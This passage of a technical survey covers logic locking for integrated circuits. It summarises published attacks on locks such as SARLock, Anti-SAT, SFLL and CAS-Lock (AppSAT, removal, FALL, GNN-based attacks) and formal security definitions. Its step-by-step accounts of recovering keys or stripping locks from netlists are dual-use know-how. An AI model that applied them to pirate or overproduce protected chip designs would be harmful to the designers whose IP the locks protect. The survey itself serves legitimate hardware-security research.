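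The random inputs also keep the solver from getting stuck on the Anti-SAT block. Shamsi and colleagues tested this on circuits with nine inputs, which were small enough for them to count every error exactly. The ordinary attack spent many rounds on the block while the rest of the key remained wrong. Adding random inputs to the formula when the key gave wrong outputs for them shortened this phase considerably.

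In tests on 71 benchmark circuits locked with both Anti-SAT and random XOR or XNOR gates, AppSAT recovered a correct key for the XOR and XNOR gates in 68. It never needed more than 1,200 queries. Two of the three failures were on c2670, whose own AND tree hid some key bits, but the recovered circuit's output was almost always correct there too.

Shamsi and colleagues confirmed these keys by comparing the unlocked circuits with the originals, which a real attacker doesn't have. Random tests give weaker assurance, since 300 inputs without an error rule out with reasonable confidence only error rates above about 1%. That may be enough to sell cheap surplus chips, but not to use the circuit in a safety-critical machine.

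The Double DIP attack gives a firmer guarantee against SARLock. It uses the solver to search for an input on which two keys give one output and two other keys give a different one, so the chip's output rules out at least two wrong keys. No such input exists for SARLock alone. When the solver can't find one, only SARLock's part of the key is still unknown.

This attack is also easy to defeat. Shamsi and colleagues point out that a designer can add a key bit that does nothing. Every key then has an equivalent, so every useful input removes keys in pairs. Anti-SAT has many equivalent keys by design, so Double DIP doesn't work on it either. AppSAT doesn't depend on whether keys have equivalents. A third method, from Shen, Rezaei and Zhou in *SAT‐based Bit‐flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions*, flips key bits to find which of the two locks each belongs to, then attacks the locks separately.

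### Repairing the errors or removing the block

An attacker who wants a fully correct circuit can repair the few errors that remain. Shamsi and colleagues describe the 2017 bypass attack, in which the attacker picks two keys and uses the solver to list the inputs where their outputs differ. With SARLock, two wrong keys differ on only two inputs. On the small circuit, keys 000 and 011 differ on inputs 000 and 011. The attacker queries the working chip on both inputs and finds that key 000 is wrong only on input 000. The attacker then loads that key and adds a few gates that detect input 000 and correct the output. This takes two queries, compared with seven for the SAT attack.

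An attacker without a working chip can make a cruder repair by building three copies of the locked circuit, giving each a different key and taking a majority vote on the output. No two SARLock keys give a wrong output on the same input, so at least two copies are always right. Both repairs make the circuit larger and slower, and the vote more than triples its size, so they are less attractive for chips sold in volume.

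Removal attacks avoid this effort by cutting out the lock. The attacker first has to locate it in the netlist, which is easy with Anti-SAT. If its inputs and keys are random, the four-input AND gate outputs 1 with a probability of 1/16, and the NAND gate does so with a probability of 15/16. With 64 inputs, the AND gate almost always outputs 0 and the NAND gate almost always outputs 1. A signal's skew is its probability of being 1, minus one half. The final gate of the block therefore has one input with a skew close to −1/2 and another with a skew close to +1/2, and Zhou and Zhang note that such pairs are rare in ordinary circuits. The attacker ranks all gates by the difference in skew between their inputs. If several score highly, the right one is the gate that every key bit of the block feeds into. Fixing that gate's output at 0 gives the attacker the original circuit, without knowing the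 key or querying a chip.

Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues published this attack in *Security Analysis of Anti-SAT* (2016), about three months after Xie and Srivastava's paper. It worked on every variant of the block in under two minutes, including in circuits of up to 22,000 gates. SARLock, which the same four researchers had invented, was no safer. Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues explain in *Provably-Secure Logic Locking* (2017) that an attacker can trace the key inputs forward to SARLock's comparator and cut that out as well.

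Hiding the Anti-SAT block among additional key gates did not protect it for long. AppSAT can recover the additional key bits, while its guesses for the block's bits keep changing from round to round, which reveals where the block is. Shamsi and colleagues found the block's output on all their benchmarks in a similar way, by looking for wires whose values still differed between the remaining keys.

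Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues compared how each lock fares against each attack:

| Attack | XOR gates at random | Interfering XOR gates | SARLock | Anti-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading single key bits | broken | resists | resists | resists |
| SAT attack | broken | broken | resists | resists |
| AppSAT | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| Removal | resists | resists | broken | broken |

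The old XOR locks resist removal because an attacker who cuts out a key gate has to know whether to replace it with a wire or an inverter. SARLock and Anti-SAT lack this protection. Their designers measured success by the number of rounds the SAT attack needed, and the simplest way to raise that number was to attach a separate block that almost never changed the circuit's output. AppSAT and the bypass attack exploit how rarely the block causes errors, while removal attacks cut the block out. None of this contradicts Xie and Srivastava's proof, which covers only the SAT attack. The next generation of locks, beginning with TTLock, changed the original circuit so that cutting out the added block would leave errors.

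### Making the solver slow

Other designers left the number of queries low and tried to make each round take longer, as multipliers naturally do. This approach doesn't require wrong keys to be nearly harmless, so it avoids the trade-off. They have added structures that are hard for solvers, such as blocks of the AES cipher or networks of switches that rearrange wires according to the key. Liu and colleagues consider the extra chip area these structures need impractical for most circuits.

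Look-up tables hide what a gate does as well as whether its output is inverted. But a circuit with enough of them to stop the SAT attack would be close to a programmable chip, and would use as much area and power as one.

Cyclic locks add feedback loops, in which a gate's output can affect its own input. The standard SAT attack assumes that an input and a key determine a single value for every wire, and a loop can break this assumption. If a wire loops back through an inverter, the formula requires it to equal its own opposite, which is impossible. If it loops back unchanged, both 0 and 1 satisfy the formula. The solver may then find two different outputs for the same key and keep returning an input that rules out no keys.

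Attackers responded with CycSAT, which adds conditions to the formula to exclude keys that leave a loop closed. *SRCLock* (Roshanisefat, Mardani Kamali and Sasan, 2018) argued that a properly built cyclic lock would still take exponential effort to break with either the SAT attack or CycSAT. A year later, Knechtel and colleagues wrote that tailored formulas had challenged the first cyclic locks.

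The locks with hard structures had similar problems. *Breaking CAS-Lock and Its Variants by Exploiting Structural Traces* reports that attackers broke them with more compact formulas and with neural networks. Much of the difficulty had come from how the attack encoded the structure for the solver, and a better encoding removed that part. In *GenUnlock*, Chen, Fu and colleagues replaced the solver for such circuits with a genetic algorithm, which searches for keys by repeatedly combining and varying the best candidates found so far.

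A designer who relies on slow solving can also prove less about the lock's security. The number of queries the SAT attack needs to break SARLock follows from the lock's truth table, but no one can derive a minimum solving time from the circuit alone.

In 2022, Zhong and Guin listed 49 publications on locks designed after the SAT attack and sorted them into seven families. They listed three attacks against the eight publications on look-up tables, and another three against the six on cyclic locks. The family that includes SARLock and Anti-SAT had 11 publications and 18 attacks, and every family had at least two attacks.

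## Stripped-functionality locking: a proof of security and its defeat

An attacker who cuts SARLock or Anti-SAT out of a netlist is left with the designer's complete original circuit. In 2017, three of SARLock's four inventors and several colleagues proposed having the factory build a slightly wrong circuit that only the right key corrects. They proved theorems about the scheme's resistance to three kinds of attack. In 2018, other researchers found the key using an attack that none of the theorems covered.

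### A circuit that is wrong on purpose

TTLock is the simplest lock of this kind. The designer picks one secret input, the protected pattern, and changes the circuit so that it gives the wrong output for that input. A separate restore unit compares every input with the key and flips the output when the two match. If the key equals the protected pattern, the flip cancels the built-in error. Any other key leaves that error in place and adds a second one on the input that matches the key.

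Suppose the designer of the three-input circuit from the previous sections chooses 110 as the protected pattern. The correct output for 110 is 0, so the factory builds a circuit that outputs 1 for that input. Loading the key 110 corrects the error, while a chip with the key 000 gives the wrong output for both 110 and 000. An attacker who removes the restore unit gets a circuit that still gives the wrong output for 110.

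TTLock behaves almost like SARLock against the SAT attack, because nearly every query rules out only one wrong key. The exception is the protected pattern, 110. All seven wrong keys give the wrong output for it, so an attacker who happens to query it rules them all out at once.

Yasin and colleagues generalised the idea as stripped-functionality logic locking, or SFLL. Their main version, SFLL-HD, uses the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two strings differ. The manufactured circuit gives the wrong output for every input pattern at distance $h$ from the correct key, and the restore unit flips the output whenever the input is at distance $h$ from whatever key the chip holds. The value of $h$ is not secret, and setting $h = 0$ gives TTLock. A $k$-bit key protects $\binom{k}{h}$ patterns.

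In another version, SFLL-flex, the designer lists the patterns to protect, and the chip stores the list in tamper-proof memory as its key. This lets the designer put the errors where they do damage, such as in a processor's restricted address ranges or the patterns an intrusion detector looks for.

### Three definitions and a formula

Yasin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the attacker recovers a circuit that is right on every input. They define security separately for each kind of attack:

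- A lock is $\lambda$-secure against the SAT attack if an attacker who makes $q$ queries to a working chip, where $q$ grows only polynomially with $\lambda$, succeeds with a probability of at most $q/2^\lambda$.
- It is $\lambda$-secure against sensitization, the 2012 attack that reads single key bits at the output, if $\lambda$ key bits are pairwise secure. This means that the attacker can't make one bit of a pair visible without controlling the other.
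- It is $\lambda$-resilient against removal if the circuit that remains after the attacker cuts out the lock errs on $\lambda$ input patterns.

SFLL-HD is $k$-secure against sensitization because all the key bits meet inside the restore unit. Against removal it is $2^{n-k}\binom{k}{h}$-resilient, where $n$ is the number of circuit inputs. The key covers only $k$ of them, so each protected pattern stands for $2^{n-k}$ full inputs. Against the SAT attack, the security level is

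$$k - \left\lceil \log_2 \binom{k}{h} \right\rceil .$$

The proof of this last formula assumes that the attacker needs to hit a protected pattern and can do no better than try patterns at random. Each try then succeeds with a probability of about $\binom{k}{h}/2^k$, and $q$ tries succeed with about $q$ times that probability. Comparing this with the allowed $q/2^\lambda$ gives the formula.

With a 32-bit key and $h = 4$ there are 35,960 protected patterns, slightly more than $2^{15}$. The logarithm rounds up to 16, which leaves a security level of 16 bits. (The paper prints 15.) About one input in 119,000 is then a protected pattern. The same calculation for a 128-bit key shows what the designer gives up by raising $h$:

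| $h$ | Protected patterns | Security against the SAT attack | Share of inputs still wrong after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 128 bits | $2.9 \times 10^{-39}$ |
| 4 | $1.1 \times 10^{7}$ | 104 bits | $3.1 \times 10^{-32}$ |
| 8 | $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ | 87 bits | $4.2 \times 10^{-27}$ |
| 12 | $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ | 73 bits | $7.0 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| 64 | $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ | 3 bits | 7% |

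This is the trade-off between SAT resilience and output corruption again. The removal theorem makes it look milder because resilience is stated in terms of the number of wrong patterns, not their share of all inputs. A circuit with 228 inputs, locked with a 128-bit key and $h = 0$, is $2^{100}$-resilient by this definition, yet after removal it errs on only one input in $2^{128}$, which someone selling surplus chips would never notice. SFLL-flex partly addresses this, since the few wrong patterns may be precisely the ones a customer needs.

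The SAT theorem is also weaker than a worst-case guarantee. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) points out that SFLL, unlike SARLock, doesn't force the attack to make exponentially many queries, since one lucky query can end it when $h = 0$. Estimates of the average number of queries assume that the solver picks inputs uniformly at random and that a single protected pattern is enough to finish the attack. The second assumption is generally false when $h$ lies strictly between 0 and $k$.

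### Tests and a working processor

Yasin and colleagues ran the SAT attack on ten benchmark circuits with keys of 11 to 14 bits, because attacking longer keys would have taken too long. The number of queries grew exponentially with key length, as they had predicted. On one circuit with a 14-bit key, the number of queries fell from about 15,000 at $h = 0$ to about 5,000 at $h = 2$.

AppSAT, which looks only for an approximately correct circuit, did better against low settings of $h$. With its usual 50 random test inputs, it stopped too early and returned a wrong key for all ten circuits. But when Yasin and colleagues gave it 1,000 random inputs on a circuit with a 32-bit key, it quickly found an approximate circuit for every $h$ up to 3. At $h = 4$, both AppSAT and the SAT attack timed out after 48 hours.

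The lock added little overhead to large circuits. With 128-bit keys, SFLL-HD increased the area of the five largest benchmarks by 10% and their power use by 6%, and made them slightly faster. On the five smallest, it increased area by 28% and power use by 50%.

The team also had the ARM Cortex-M0, a small processor for microcontrollers, manufactured with and without locking in a 65-nanometre process. The locked version combined 128-bit SFLL-HD at $h = 0$ with a conventional 128-bit XOR lock, added to corrupt the output. Both locks protected the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. The locked chip ran a small program that added two numbers when given the right key, but went into an infinite loop when given a wrong one. The locks increased area by 1.6%, power by 5.6% and delay by 5.4%.

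The SAT attack on the processor did not finish in 48 hours. AppSAT finished after 46 hours without recovering the SFLL key, which the paper counts as a failure. But AppSAT can reduce a combination of XOR locking and SFLL to SFLL alone, and a processor with the right XOR key and a wrong SFLL key would give wrong outputs for only two of the $2^{128}$ possible input patterns.

Yasin and colleagues concluded that SFLL "provably thwarts all known and anticipated attacks". But they had used ordinary design software to turn the altered circuit into gates, and they acknowledged in their limitations section that the resulting netlists "may leave behind traces for an attacker to exploit". They planned to modify such software later and offer guarantees against these attacks.

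### Reading the key from the netlist

*Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (Sirone and Subramanyan, 2018) used those traces to find the key with an attack called FALL. Subramanyan had also co-invented the SAT attack. FALL exploits the gates that create the built-in error. The restore unit looks the same for every key, but these gates depend on the protected pattern, which the factory has to build into the chip.

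Their example is a circuit with four inputs,

$$y = (a \land b) \lor (b \land c) \lor (c \land a) \lor d,$$

and the protected pattern $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=0$, $d=1$, or 1001. A gate $F$ computes $a \land \lnot b \land \lnot c \land d$, which is 1 only on that pattern, and an XOR gate uses it to flip the output. The restore unit compares the four inputs with the four key bits. To change the key to 1111, the designer would have to change $F$ as well, by removing the inverters on $b$ and $c$. Anyone who can find $F$ can therefore read off the key.

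Finding it takes some work, because design software rearranges the gates to save area. After this step neither $F$ nor the comparators are recognisable in the example, even to someone who has the original circuit beside it. Asking of every gate whether it computes the error function for some key is too slow, since that question belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than satisfiability. FALL narrows the search instead:

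1. The attacker lists all gates that depend on exactly one circuit input and one key bit, and uses a SAT solver to check which of them act as XOR or XNOR gates. These are the restore unit's comparators. They show which key bit belongs to which input.
2. The attacker then looks for gates that depend on exactly those circuit inputs and on no key bits. In the example two gates remain.
3. For each candidate, the attacker tests how its output responds to each input. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 can switch $F$ on but never off, so the key bit for $a$ is 1. Raising $b$ can only switch $F$ off, so its key bit is 0. Doing this for all four inputs gives 1001.
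4. A last call to the solver checks that the gate really is the error function for that key.

The test in step 3 works only for $h = 0$. At $h = 1$, the gate $F$ outputs 1 on the four patterns that differ from 1001 in one bit: 0001, 1101, 1011 and 1000. The attacker uses the solver to find two of these that differ from each other in two bits, for example 0001 and 1101. Each differs from the key in one bit, and these must be different bits because the patterns are two bits apart. So wherever the patterns agree, they match the key, which gives $c = 0$ and $d = 1$. The patterns 1011 and 1000 likewise give $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. For general $h$, the attacker uses patterns that are $2h$ bits apart. This works if $h$ is at most a quarter of the key length, and a slower method works for $h$ up to nearly half the key length.

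None of these steps needs a working chip.

### How many circuits fell

Sirone and Subramanyan locked 20 benchmark circuits at four settings of $h$, with keys of up to 64 bits, and gave each attack 1,000 seconds. FALL defeated 65 of the 80 locked circuits. In 58 cases it produced exactly one key, so the attacker needed only the netlist.

FALL failed on 15 circuits. Two were TTLock circuits with only ten key bits, where the design software had merged the error gates completely into the rest of the circuit. Sirone and Subramanyan doubt that software could do this for patterns of more than about 16 bits. A ten-bit key also gives no protection against the ordinary SAT attack, which broke both circuits. The other 13 failures were all at the highest setting, where $h$ was a third of the key length and the slower method ran out of time. For a 64-bit key, SFLL's own formula gives that setting a security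 level of only 8 bits. FALL broke every circuit at the two middle settings, and it also broke the seven largest with 128-bit keys.

In the other seven successful cases, FALL returned more than one candidate. In four of them, the candidates were the right key and the same key with every bit flipped, because the circuit contained both $F$ and its negation. The longest list had 36 candidates, out of about 69 billion possible keys.

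To choose between candidates, Sirone and Subramanyan developed key confirmation, a method that does need a working chip. The SAT attack is slow against SFLL because it has to rule out every wrong key. Key confirmation starts with one candidate, and the solver looks for an input on which that key and some other key produce different outputs. If the chip's output for that input differs from the candidate's, the attacker drops the candidate and tries the next. If the solver finds no more such inputs, the candidate is correct.

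In the four-input example, one well-chosen query is enough to identify the key. On input 1001, the key 1001 gives the output 1 and every other key gives 0. The chip outputs 1, so the key must be 1001. If the attacker had suspected 1000 instead, querying input 1000 would have ruled it out, because the chip outputs 0 there and the key 1000 gives 1.

Key confirmation ran orders of magnitude faster than the SAT attack, with the same guarantee of correctness. It isn't specific to SFLL, and an attacker can use it to check a guess from any source, including a machine-learning model whose guesses are often right but come without proof.

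### What the theorems left out

The theorems are still true. The proof for SFLL-HD assumes an attacker "oblivious to the protected input cubes", meaning the protected patterns, who can learn about them only by querying a chip. The removal theorem covers an attacker who cuts out the restore unit and keeps the remaining circuit without examining it, but FALL does examine that circuit. According to the survey *Threats on Logic Locking* (2019), SFLL withstood all previously formulated attacks until a new one broke it.

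The number of queries the SAT attack needs depends only on the locked circuit's truth table, but what an attacker can learn from the netlist depends on how the gates are arranged. *Hide & Seek* (Patnaik, Limaye and Sinanoglu, 2022) separately defines algorithmic security, which limits an attacker who makes queries, and structural security, which limits one who inspects the gates. SFLL's proof covered only algorithmic security.

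Structural attacks can even undo the algorithmic protection. Zhong and Guin observe that the unit that creates the errors computes the same function as the restore unit does with the correct key. An attacker who can extract both units can run the SAT attack on them, using the error unit instead of a working chip to get the correct outputs.

The built-in errors can also show up in the circuit's behaviour. In an ordinary circuit with many inputs, changing one input bit often leaves the output unchanged. But when an input triggers an isolated error, changing almost any of its bits makes the error disappear. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that uses a solver to search for such unusually sensitive inputs, and it finds the protected patterns in many benchmarks. A designer can respond by making the circuit wrong on neighbouring inputs as well, so that the protected ones no longer stand out.

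### Repairs and further attacks

While Sirone and Subramanyan were working on FALL, Yang, Tang and Sinanoglu developed another attack on SFLL-HD, called SFLL-HD-Unlocked. They located the error unit by manual inspection and then found the key by solving linear equations. According to *GNNUnlock* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2021), the attack doesn't work when $h$ is 4 or less. Sinanoglu had helped invent SFLL, and he later co-wrote several more attacks on it and its successors.

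Alrahis and colleagues wanted an attack that didn't depend on the details of one lock. They treated the netlist as a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as edges, and used a graph neural network to decide which gates belonged to the original design and which to the lock. The network classified each gate using the gate's connections and the types of gates within two steps of it. They trained it on other circuits that they had locked in the same way with random keys.

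Across 564 circuits locked with Anti-SAT, TTLock or SFLL-HD, the network classified more than 99% of the gates correctly, and simple rules about how such locks must be connected fixed the remaining mistakes. The attacker then deletes the lock, which leaves a clean netlist but no key, so the attack helps someone who wants to copy the design more than someone with surplus locked chips. To show why the network was needed, Alrahis and colleagues also locked 192 designs with $h$ at half the key length, and neither FALL nor SFLL-HD-Unlocked found any of the keys. According to SFLL's formula, that setting gives almost no protection against the SAT attack, but the network attacks such designs without a chip.

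CAS-Lock was designed to improve on Anti-SAT. Its designers replaced the large AND gates with a chain of alternating AND and OR gates, and gave proofs that it resisted the SAT attack while corrupting more outputs. In the original version, an attacker could switch off the lock by giving both halves the same key. The designers fixed this by adding random inversions.

In *Breaking CAS-Lock and Its Variants by Exploiting Structural Traces* (2021), Sengupta, Limaye and Sinanoglu broke the repaired version in two ways. All the key bits feed into one wire that flips the output. In the first attack, they traced back from the output to find that wire and fixed it at a constant value, which recovered 14 of 15 benchmark circuits in about 13 seconds each. The two halves of the lock also combine their key bits with the same circuit inputs, so the wiring shows which bits form a pair. In the second attack,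 they fixed one bit in each pair, and the SAT attack then found a working key for all 15 circuits. With 160-bit keys, it needed at most 1,379 queries, compared with $2^{80}$ in theory.

A variant called Mirrored CAS-Lock has a built-in error, as SFLL does. Sengupta and colleagues broke 14 of 15 circuits locked with it, without a chip, using a copy of the locking block to answer the solver's queries. They blame the design software, which is built to save area, power and time and had no instructions to hide anything. Their results hardly changed when they switched to another company's software.

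### Which SFLL variants still stand

Some later versions of SFLL create the error by removing logic from the circuit, so there is no added error unit to find. One of these, SFLL-rem, survived an international competition for attackers before an attack called SPI broke it. FALL could not break SFLL-flex because the patterns in SFLL-flex need not share a Hamming distance.

Patnaik and colleagues broke both, along with 12 other schemes, nine of the 14 for the first time. They recovered the key from every one of 30,000 locked circuits. Their attack on locks with a built-in secret uses chip-testing software, as the 2012 attack on single key bits did. A test for a wire stuck at 0 has to set that wire to 1. In the four-input example, only the input 1001 sets the output of $F$ to 1, so asking the software for a test of that wire returns 1001, which is the key. In some circuits this gives only part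 of the key, and the SAT attack, which needs a working chip, has to find the rest.

SFLL-fault is not among the 14. Knechtel and colleagues knew of no attack on it in 2019, but Sengupta and colleagues note that it corrupts few outputs, which lets an attacker recover an approximate circuit. Li, Zhao and colleagues report two practical drawbacks of SFLL-fault in *ObfusLock* (2023): finding all the inputs affected by the removed logic takes hours for a circuit of a few thousand gates, and the key grows with the number of protected patterns.

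Li and colleagues' own lock builds its error unit from parts of the original circuit, then rewrites the two together until no single wire reveals the error. They prove that the lock resists query-based attacks. It also withstood the known structural attacks they tested, but they don't claim a proof against structural attacks in general. "It seems impossible to exhaust all possible structural analyses", they write, so they aim to leave an attacker with too many candidate wires to check.

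### Schemes and attacks since 2025

SCONE, an SFLL-style lock published in 2025, adds $m$ extra inputs to a circuit with $n$ inputs, each an XOR of some of the original ones. Its designers argued that this enlarges a brute-force search from $2^n$ to $2^{n+m}$, but *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (Saha, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the search stays at $2^n$. For example, if three inputs $x_1, x_2, x_3$ gain the extra inputs $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_2 \oplus x_3$, the circuit has five inputs, but only eight of the 32 combinations can occur, because the first three bits determine the other two.

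When the chip computes the extra inputs itself, an attacker can also work out the formulas from the netlist with simple linear algebra. Saha and colleagues did this on every circuit they tried, including a Cortex-M0. This removes the added protection, though it does not by itself reveal the key. They then proposed a repair with nonlinear formulas and offered the same kind of evidence for it that SCONE had when it was new, reporting that it resisted both the attacks used to evaluate SCONE and their own.

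Other researchers now warn against this inference. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) advises against using "SAT-resistant" as a synonym for secure locking, and *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) says that the methods that make SARLock and SFLL resilient to SAT attacks also leave localised traces in the netlist.

Language models have made locks quicker to build and test. *LockForge* (2025) uses several models together to turn a published paper on a locking scheme into working code. The survey *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes another system, Hector, which checks its locked circuits for correctness, runs the SAT attack on them and revises them.

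Attackers can use the same models to understand a netlist. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, split netlists into small pieces, had language models rewrite each piece as readable hardware code, and kept only rewrites that a formal tool proved equivalent. This method succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, compared with six when a model received the whole netlist at once. With a cheap model, the median cost was under a dollar.

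Rearranging the gates without changing their function did not stop the method. When the circuit was locked with XOR and XNOR key gates, the method produced readable code for the locked circuit but did not find the key, so it did not recover the original design. Efe and colleagues did not test SFLL, but the main obstacle for FALL was finding one gate in a rearranged netlist, and readable code would probably make that easier.

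Aksoy and colleagues tested several established locks in 2026, and existing attacks broke all of them with little computing effort. A structural attack called KRATT broke TTLock and Anti-SAT. The researchers concluded that locks without a provably secure component, such as a cipher, "are broken by existing attacks or will be broken by possible attacks", so they built their own lock around a block cipher.

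## What a general proof of security for a chip lock requires and assumes

Each theorem about SFLL covered one kind of attack, and FALL was a different kind. A general proof would cover every attack possible with given resources, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It first requires a definition of what the attacker must not learn. Researchers proposed several definitions between 2017 and 2022, but some were impossible for any lock to meet, and another was so weak that a "lock" that published the original circuit would have met it.

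### Meerkat and the attacker without a chip

El Massad and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2017, after showing that a netlist alone reveals much of the key. Their desynthesis attack automates the reasoning that ruled out the key 00 in the three-input circuit. The attacker picks a random key, works out which function the locked netlist computes with it, and uses ordinary design software to build a new netlist for that function. With the right key, the new netlist should closely resemble the locked one minus its key gates. The attacker measures the difference by counting the gates of each type in both netlists and adding up the squared differences between the counts. The attacker then tries every key that differs from the current one in a single bit, switches to the one that gives the smallest difference, and repeats until no single-bit change reduces it further.

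On eight benchmark circuits, the attack averaged 20 to 24 correct bits for a 32-bit key and 42 to 47 for a 64-bit key, whereas random guessing gets half the bits right. It did about equally well against EPIC and against interfering key gates. The best run recovered 59 of 64 bits. The attacker doesn't know which five are wrong, but only about 7.6 million keys differ from the recovered key in exactly five places. Anyone who later obtains a working chip can therefore soon find the correct key.

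The attack succeeds because the design software first finds a compact netlist for the right function, and the locking software adds key gates only afterwards. A wrong key usually gives a function for which the software would have built a different netlist. To prevent this, El Massad and colleagues require that every key explain the netlist equally well. If $f$ is the designer's function, $k^*$ the correct key, $N$ the locked netlist and $f_k$ the function that $N$ computes with another key $k$, then a secure lock satisfies

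$$\Pr[\mathrm{Lock}(f, k^*) = N] = \Pr[\mathrm{Lock}(f_k, k) = N] \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Their lock, Meerkat, achieves this by locking the function before software turns it into gates. It represents the function as a decision diagram, a flowchart that checks one input at each step and follows one of two branches. If the inputs always come in the same order and the diagram has no redundant steps, each function has exactly one diagram. Meerkat picks steps at random, and at each one a key bit determines whether the two branches are swapped.

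The three-input circuit from the earlier sections has a diagram with four steps, one that checks A, two that check B and one that checks C. Suppose Meerkat puts a key bit on the step that checks A. The right value gives the designer's function, and the wrong value gives the same function with A inverted, which is wrong on the four inputs where B is 1. If the designer had wanted that other function, its diagram would have had the same shape, and locking it at the same step with the opposite key bit would have produced an identical locked diagram. The attacker therefore has no reason to prefer either key, however much computing power they have. The design software that later turns the locked diagram into gates can't reveal the key either, because it receives the same diagram in both cases.

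Someone with a working chip can settle the matter by trying one input with B set to 1. Meerkat's proof doesn't cover this attacker, or one who already has an idea of what the chip does. The lock also makes circuits larger. With a 64-bit key, it enlarged the largest benchmark circuit by 43%, and locking only the instruction decoder of a 32-bit processor enlarged the core by 37%. For multipliers and encryption units, the diagrams grow too large to use.

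### How definitions for the attacker with a chip went wrong

Every query to a working chip reveals a correct output, so a definition of security against this attacker has to account for what queries alone would reveal. In their 2019 impossibility paper, Shamsi and colleagues proposed a strict definition called approximate functional secrecy. The attacker has the locked netlist, makes $q$ queries and must return a circuit that errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The lock is secure if the attacker does hardly any better than someone who makes $q$ queries and guesses every remaining output at random.

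This baseline is a problem because an attacker can often learn a function from examples. Shamsi and Jin's *In Praise of Exact-Functional-Secrecy in Circuit Locking* considers a circuit that almost always outputs 0. After a few queries, an attacker can guess that the output is always 0 and be nearly right without looking at the netlist. Shamsi and colleagues used results from learning theory to show that, for large classes of circuits, no lock can meet the definition at exponential strength.

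They also defined two weaker goals that a lock can reach. Exact functional secrecy sets $\varepsilon$ to 0, so an attacker who gets a single output wrong has failed. SARLock and similar schemes are designed for this, and Shamsi and Jin argue that it is worth having where rare inputs matter. Control circuits contain many comparators that react to one particular value, and a designer can build the lock into those with little overhead. "Best-possible" approximate secrecy instead changes the baseline, requiring that the attacker do hardly any better than the best learner who can query the chip and knows the circuit's size but has never seen the netlist.

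Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking*, examined these and other definitions and found errors in most of them:

- The definition published with SFLL, even in a generalised form, requires every attacker to fail on every circuit. But an attacker who ignores the netlist and always answers "it's this adder" succeeds whenever the circuit is that adder, so no lock can qualify.
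- Best-possible secrecy, as written, compares the attacker with every learner who lacks the netlist, including hopeless ones. Some learner always does much worse than the attacker, so again no lock qualifies. (Shamsi and colleagues did note that they meant the strongest learner.)
- A definition by Di Crescenzo and colleagues requires only that, for each circuit, some learner without the netlist does as well as the attacker. That learner may depend on the circuit and so may already know it. A lock that hands the foundry the original circuit therefore counts as secure.

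All three definitions express a sensible idea, but they fix the circuit, the attacker and the learner in the wrong order. Of ten locks that Beerel and colleagues list from the years after the SAT attack, seven had no security definition, two had a flawed one and one had a sound one.

Chhotaray and Shrimpton give the sound definition in *Hardening Circuit-Design IP Against Reverse-Engineering Attacks*. They draw the secret function at random from a set that represents what the attacker already knows, then let the attacker try to recover it. They also separate recovering the function from recovering the key. Hiding the key is not enough, because a designer could attach an unused random 128-bit key to the original circuit, and an attacker who could not find the key could still recover the function.

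Chhotaray and Shrimpton's lock, OneChaff, gives the foundry a decoy function that differs from the real one on some randomly chosen inputs, and stores the corrections in a protected table. For circuits with one output bit, they proved a limit on an attacker's chance of recovering the exact function. But a practical table can correct only a tiny share of the inputs. With a 64-bit input and a million corrections, the decoy is wrong on about one input in 18 trillion, so the foundry receives a nearly perfect circuit, as it does with SARLock.

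### Comparing the attacker with someone who never sees the netlist

A definition of security that counts an attack as successful only if it recovers the whole function also misses partial leaks. Beerel and colleagues describe a lock that, where possible, splits a circuit into two independent halves and locks only one. An attacker can't reconstruct the full circuit, so the lock meets the definition. But if the finished product uses only the outputs of the unlocked half, the attacker has everything they need.

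To rule this out, Beerel and colleagues adapted a standard method from cryptography. Masserova, Garg and colleagues (2022) did the same independently in *Logic Locking - Connecting Theory and Practice*. The method compares the attacker with a simulator, someone who has the same access to a working chip but never receives the locked netlist. If the simulator can produce whatever the attacker can, the attacker gained nothing from the netlist.

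Let $C$ be the original circuit, $L$ the locked one and $\ell(C)$ the information that the designer accepts revealing, such as the number of gates. A superscript $C$ means that the person can query a working chip. A lock is secure if for every efficient attacker $A$ there is an efficient simulator $S$ such that

$$A^{C}(L, \ell(C)) \approx S^{C}(\ell(C)),$$

where $\approx$ means that no efficient test can tell the two results apart. Beerel and colleagues state this with explicit limits. The attacker answers a yes-or-no question about the circuit, and the probability of a "yes" may differ between attacker and simulator by at most a small number $\delta$. The question can be anything, such as whether the last output bit ever depends on the third input, so the definition covers partial leaks as well as full recovery.

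They also give a stricter definition as a game. The attacker knows two circuits with the same permitted leakage. The designer locks one of them at random, and the attacker must guess which one. The lock is secure if no attacker guesses correctly with probability above $\tfrac12 + \delta$. The attacker has no working chip in this game, because a single query on an input where the circuits differ would reveal which one was locked.

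A lock that passes the game also satisfies the simulation definition, even though the game may look less demanding. The simulator can lock any other circuit with the same leakage and give it to the attacker, while passing the attacker's queries on to the real chip. An attacker who behaved differently with this substitute could use the difference to win the game. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a lock includes the circuit's output for the all-zero input in the netlist. A simulator can learn this output with one query, so the lock can still satisfy the simulation definition, but it fails the game whenever the two circuits differ on that input.

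EPIC fails the game because it leaves nearly all the original gates in place, so an attacker who knows both circuits can see which one the designer locked.

### Universal circuits and what they cost

To meet these definitions, a designer can give the foundry a netlist that doesn't depend on the secret circuit. A universal circuit $U$ has extra inputs for a program $p$, and for every circuit $C$ up to a given size there is a program that makes

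$$U(p, x) = C(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The designer has the foundry build $U$ and keeps $p$ as the key.

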